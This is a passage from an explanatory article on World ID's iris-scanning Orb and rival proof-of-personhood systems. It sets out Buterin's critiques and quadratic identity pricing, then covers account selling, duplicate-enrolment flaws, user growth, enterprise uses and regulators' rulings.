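Buterin proposed meeting that challenge by using the Orb to start the graph. A network that grows from a few hundred friends of its founders will either miss large parts of the world or admit communities its members know nothing about, but he wrote that one starting from tens of millions of biometric ID holders "could actually work". It would rely mainly on biometrics at first, then more on vouching as the vouching algorithms improved.

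This fits how SybilRank works. At Tuenti, Cao and colleagues spread about 100 hand-checked seeds over the communities in a network of 11 million users, because trust reaches poorly connected groups slowly. Millions of Orb users in many countries would cover far more communities. But the algorithm's guarantee limits only the trust that leaks across attack edges, and a fake seed has trust from the start. If many World IDs belonged to buyers or a corrupt Orb maker, their fake seeds would make the graph unreliable too. BrightID asked why the seeds shouldn't come from electronic passports instead.

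### The 2025 objection to one ID per person

In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (June 2025), Buterin treats zero-knowledge (ZK) passport proofs and World ID as nearly equivalent. He argues that most of the danger comes from the fact that both give each person exactly one ID.

Even if the cryptography works perfectly, Buterin expects people to lose the option of a second account on a site. Today an ordinary person can manage about five Google accounts, and so can keep a public identity apart from a private one. World ID can give a user a different identifier for each action on a site, but Buterin expects social media companies to choose one fixed identifier per user because it suits them. Each person would then be limited to one account per site, though the site may not know their legal name.

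Coercion is the other danger. A user's identifiers on different sites all come from one secret on the phone, so a government or employer who forces the user to hand over that secret can link the identifiers. With ordinary accounts, someone under pressure can reveal two and hide a third. A site could help by taking part in computing the user's identifier for that site, so that the user couldn't reveal it alone, but this wouldn't work for services that run without a live operator.

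One-per-person systems also handle errors badly. Stateless people have no passport, dual citizens can have two, and an injury can make an eye unreadable. A hostile state could print millions of false passports, and Buterin imagines criminals growing body parts to produce biometric IDs in bulk.

### N identities for N squared

Buterin doesn't want to replace identity with a fee for accounts, because payments meant for everyone can't depend on ability to pay, and a flat price favours the rich in a vote. In his model of voting, if Ana has ten times Ben's resources, she can buy ten times as many votes. She also has ten times as much at stake, so each vote is worth ten times as much to her, and her total benefit is 100 times Ben's. To cancel this out, the cost of *N* identities should grow as *N*².

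Under the quadratic rule, if the first identity costs one dollar, five cost 25 dollars and 10,000 cost 100 million dollars, compared with 10,000 dollars at a flat dollar each. An activist can therefore afford a few pseudonyms, while someone with 100 times another person's budget gets only ten times as many identities. Because the number of identities per person isn't fixed, a coercer also doesn't know how many to demand. The exponent of two rests on the assumption that people's stakes grow in proportion to their wealth, which may not hold for a government trying to swing a foreign vote.

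To charge someone 19 dollars for a tenth identity, a seller has to know that the same person bought the first nine. Otherwise an attacker could buy 10,000 "first" identities at a dollar each. Buterin accepts that this ideal pricing is hard to achieve, and proposes to approximate it through pluralistic identity, in which no single issuer dominates. One version uses the social graph. The other is roughly the current system, in which most services accept several kinds of ID and most people have some kinds but not all. Each additional kind is harder to get, so the effort needed to obtain more identities rises steeply without anyone setting a price. Someone whose eyes can't be scanned probably has a passport, and a stateless person may have some other proof.

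This stops working if one kind of ID gets close to 100% of the market, because services can then demand it alone. Buterin calls that the biggest risk from systems that try too hard to be universal. World's selfie and document checks help people who can't reach an Orb. Axios reports that Tiago Sada, the chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, compares World ID more to a CAPTCHA replacement than to a traditional identity system. Neither point would satisfy Buterin if World ID became the only login sites accepted, because his definition also rules out a single dominant platform.

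As in 2023, Buterin thinks some form of identity is necessary and wants biometric IDs to provide the first members of a social graph. His 2023 essay also included the quadratic rule, but as an optional feature. He suggested then that an application could allow five profiles per person, but by 2025 he thought a known limit of five was risky because a coercer could demand all five. His main objection by then was to the limit of one biometric ID per person, which he had counted in 2023 as a protection against the well-connected.

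More trustworthy Orbs would therefore address much of the criticism in Buterin's 2023 essay but very little of that in his 2025 essay. Blania wants each person to have one account, or a limited number, which Buterin now warns against. Buterin thanks members of World's team for discussing the 2025 essay with him, but neither Blania nor World appears to have published a reply.

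## How the Orb and its rivals have performed since 2023

More than 18 million people have enrolled at an Orb, enough to test some of what Blania and Buterin expected. Much of the available evidence comes from the company, investors in its token, and its critics, all of whom are interested parties.

### Fake and duplicate accounts

World pays people in its own token, WLD, when they enrol, so anyone who could fool the Orb with fake eyes could collect the payment repeatedly. Blania had worried that this would be a multi-billion-dollar reward for breaking a new device. In July 2025 he told Bankless that many people had attacked the Orb but that the company "did not see any kind of meaningful breaches". He added that World limits how fast each Orb can enrol people, and that its software flags an Orb with far more sign-ups than usual.

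Such limits would help against someone who stole one Orb's signing key and tried to register a million fake people, but would be less likely to catch someone who added a few a day at a busy location. They also offer little protection against a dishonest manufacturer, Buterin's main worry, as long as the manufacturer does the monitoring. Blania said outsiders would be able to monitor the whole network "pretty soon".

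Nick Pickles, the chief policy officer of Tools for Humanity, said in the podcast interview *Can This Orb Kill AI Bots?* (Bateman and Pickles, 2026) that an earlier version of the Orb had gone to DEF CON, a large hacker conference, and that the company had commissioned several security audits. This gives some further support, but Pickles is a company executive and declined to describe the protections against tampering in detail. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, in *Compressed to 0*, quote a prediction in World's own white paper that "determined actors" may spoof or compromise the Orb.

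Cost may also help explain the lack of known breaches. If Buterin was right that paying real people to enrol is cheaper than faking them, few attackers have had reason to put serious effort into attacking the Orb.

One person can also get two accounts without faking anything. In *BioBind*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2026) describe someone who starts two enrolments at once. Each search covers the database as it was before either enrolment, so both correctly find no match, and the system then adds the person twice. Wang and colleagues reproduced this fault on a model of another encrypted system, but could not tell from World's published documents whether World ID prevents it. They propose rejecting a search result if the database has changed since the search began.

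They also tested face recognition against disguise. In Bosphorus, a database of 3D face scans, people who changed their appearance got past the duplicate check in 1.8% of attempts. If each attempt were independent, 38 attempts would give someone an even chance of a second account. BioBind therefore has staff supervise enrolment and limit the number of attempts.

Buterin predicted in 2023 that phone-based biometrics would remain viable for only one or two more years. That period ended in mid-2025, and companies still use them. World itself was offering a selfie check in April 2026. That month, Blania said on The a16z Show that he expected more platforms to try face checks on phones in the coming months, and that these checks would eventually break. Pickles thinks AI has already compromised faces and voices as proof of personhood. Buterin was wrong about how soon companies would give up on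 phones, but the fact that they still use phone checks doesn't show that the checks are secure.

### Sold and rented accounts

Even a perfect iris match can't stop someone from selling their World account after enrolling, because the key on their phone works for anyone who holds it. The problem isn't unique to World. Mukherjee, Ravi and colleagues (2023) note that most online services have no direct way to check whether users have shared their credentials.

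People do seem to sell World IDs, but the evidence on how many is poor. An opinion piece, Blockworks' *Worldcoin isn’t as bad as it sounds*, put the price at as little as 30 dollars. *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT alleged a black market in verified accounts. Traders Union's *ZachXBT сompares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* describes a screenshot he shared of accounts priced as low as 50 cents each. The screenshot doesn't show that the accounts work, and at that price their owners had probably already collected the tokens. Pickles' statement is better evidence that the problem is real, since he had no reason to invent it. Asked what would stop people from passing around or selling their IDs, he said that World "did see people trying to do that" and had added protections on phones and across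 the network.

World has two other defences. The first is Face Auth, which compares a selfie with the picture from the Orb. Haig reports in *Worldcoin Pilots ‘Face Auth’ Account Verification To Prevent Fraud* that World began testing it in September 2024 to deter sales and thefts. The second, which Buterin also favoured, is letting people reset their IDs at an Orb. But according to World DAO's *World ID implementing PoP at scale*, each service chooses how strictly to authenticate its users. A bought ID therefore still works wherever a service doesn't require a face check, at least until the seller cancels it.

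Idena, the network whose members solve picture puzzles at the same time, had similar defences years earlier. It locked 20% of each member's earnings in their account, and withdrawing this money destroyed the account's verified status. Anyone who bought a key therefore risked losing the account if the seller withdrew the money. Members also had to pass a new test every one to three weeks. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, these rules discouraged members from selling accounts, and bots failed to create fake ones.

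Operators got around Idena's rules by paying people to keep taking the tests, holding their keys, and collecting the rewards, which came to between 2 and 14 dollars per person for about half an hour's work. By May 2022, 23 entities, less than 0.6% of those on the network, controlled at least 40% of the accounts and received almost half of the rewards. Three of them had about 19% of the accounts. Some groups were cooperative, but operators controlled most of them. Mikhail Nikulin, who co-wrote the study, founded Idena and holds its tokens, so he had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

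Idena is a small network that tests people with puzzles, so these percentages can't be applied to World, but operators could make money on World in the same way. If a verified account earns more than its owner would accept for the use of it, an operator can pay the owner and keep the difference, however well the system checks that the owner is unique.

Frequent face checks would at least raise the operator's costs. On Idena, operators needed each person for half an hour and could then use the key freely until the next test. If a service required a face check at every vote, they would have to bring the person back each time.

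BioBind would make such checks harder to fake. When someone uses a credential, a certified device takes a fresh biometric reading and ties it to that request. The person's phone then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the reading matches the one from enrolment. The proof took about two seconds in tests. A hacked phone can't forge a match. World's Face Auth, by contrast, does the matching on the phone, although World has drafted a version that would do it in a protected part of a cloud server.

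The BioBind prototype used faces and simulated part of the enrolment system. Its users would also need a certified capture device every time they log in, and World has struggled to give people access to one even once. BioBind would stop people from selling a key outright, but someone could still pay them to show their face at each login.

### Users, Orbs and tokens

World had enrolled 10 million people at Orbs by January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*, and Blania put the number at 14 million in July. By late September it was 16.9 million, according to Eightco (2025), which holds WLD as an investment. Growth then slowed sharply. Axios reported 17.9 million in April 2026, and Eightco (2026) reported more than 18 million in July.

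World gained over a million people a month in the late summer of 2025, but only about 150,000 a month between then and April. Blania has said the token is meant to help the network reach a critical size of roughly 100 million people, which would take about 45 more years at the slower rate.

The company also quotes a larger number, 39 million in July 2026, which includes people who have the app but have never been to an Orb. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* found the same gap in April 2025, when only 12.35 million of World's 26.1 million ID holders had verified.

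There are still very few Orbs. In July 2025 the United States had 200, and Blania said the company could not make them fast enough, though he expected many more from late September. Value The Markets' *World Foundation Closes $65 Million in WLD Token Sales Through OTC Transactions* gives a worldwide total of 948 active Orbs in about March 2026, less than 2% of the 50,000 Blania thinks the United States alone needs. Only about 1.1 million of World's users were in North America that spring. Blania planned to devote 90% of the company's effort to the United States over the following year, partly by sending Orbs to people's homes by motorbike, which he said was cheaper than putting an Orb near everyone.

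In July 2025, when the tokens paid for joining were worth about 50 dollars, Blania estimated that more than half of new users came for them, and he expected this to continue for about another year. Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that the token, WLD, was about 95% below its peak by October 2026. The falling price, the bans in several countries and the shift towards the United States, where World started late, may each explain part of the slowdown.

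Blania said in 2025 that large platforms would eventually give people a better reason to enrol. If they don't, World will have to keep paying people to sign up, and payments attract the same kind of operators who took over much of Idena.

### Who uses World ID, and for what

World has partnered with well-known companies in 2026. Tinder, which had tested World ID in Japan, extended it to the United States in April. Tinder also uses World ID to check ages in Japan, and according to Biometric Update, a Tinder executive said this took users two minutes instead of half an hour. DocuSign is adding World ID as a premium feature. Apps will pay World a fee for verifying users, so World may rely less on its token.

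On 18 October World made its Zoom product generally available to business customers. In its advertising, World cites the 2024 case of an employee at the engineering firm Arup who sent 25.6 million dollars to fraudsters after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. The product compares the face picture from the Orb, a live selfie, and frames from the Zoom video, and shows a badge next to the participant if they match. The badge lasts for 24 hours by default, but employers can extend this to 30 days, which could give someone who takes over a Zoom account plenty of time to use it.

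The Zoom check requires an Orb. Nusca (2026) reports in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* that World offers to put one in the customer's office, and that financial firms will keep Orbs on site for employees who have never enrolled. Tinder's requirements are less clear. Blania described Tinder's badge in Japan as a sign that someone had verified at an Orb, but World also lets companies accept its weaker checks.

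The five early Zoom partners are Bain Capital, OpenExchange, Outtake, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds. Torpey points out that Pantera and Bain's cryptocurrency arm had both bought WLD, so they have a financial interest in World's success. World presented the product as part of a set of tools for banks but named no bank as a customer.

These products also do little to test Blania's case for the iris. An employer who wants to know whether the finance director is really on a call needs to compare the caller with a trustworthy picture of the director, and it doesn't matter whether the director has a second World ID. A supervised face photograph, signed by the employer, could do much the same job. The iris becomes necessary when a service has to find one person among millions, for example to keep a banned user from rejoining a dating app.

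A critic quoted in Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication* objects that companies shouldn't protect their boardrooms with a network built by paying people 40 dollars in tokens to sign up. World replies that World ID 4.0 is fit for companies because it supports several keys and devices, which doesn't address how the network was built. But the objection is weak for Zoom anyway, because an employee who enrols at the office, in front of colleagues, is hardly affected if someone else sells a World ID.

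Blania blames stigma for the lack of interest in World's passport option. But Pickles recalls that two or three years ago, platforms in Australia were asking users to email a copy of their passport, so some companies will accept documents and don't need World to check them. World's experience is therefore weak evidence of the demand for passport-based proofs in general.

### Who controls the system, and what regulators decided

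Since 2023, control over the iris comparison has spread much more than control over enrolment. Four outside organisations now run the comparison, and Blania would like about 50. But in July 2025 he still described making Orbs as his own company's job, and said that nearly everyone used World ID through its World App. Pickles says the Orb is open source, which lets outsiders look for flaws in the design but not confirm that a particular Orb follows it.

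Blania also told Bankless that if a government agency asked about a user, the company could hand over records of app use and the user's transaction history, which is public anyway. He said it could not provide biometric data or a list of where the person had used World ID.

Several authorities have objected to how World gets people's consent. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because the offer of tokens had induced people to agree. In October 2025 the National Privacy Commission of the Philippines similarly called the tokens "undue influence" and ordered the company to stop. Splitting up the iris codes doesn't meet this objection, because it protects the data only after people have agreed to the scan. World could meet it by ending the payments, but that would remove people's main reason for joining.

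In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop collecting face and iris images, calling the practice "unnecessary and excessive". Blania in effect answers this objection when he argues by elimination that nothing less would work worldwide. But a regulator who thinks a passport or a selfie is enough for most services has no reason to accept that argument.

In July 2025, three months before the Philippine order, Blania said that talks with privacy regulators had taken months because he first had to explain the cryptography. He expected the remaining cases to end well "pretty soon".

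In Germany, Bavaria's data protection authority ordered World in December 2024 to provide a data deletion process that complies with European Union law. World appealed, and wanted the courts to decide whether its protected iris codes count as anonymous. The answer also affects whether World can stop people from enrolling twice, because the system can't recognise someone whose codes have been completely deleted.
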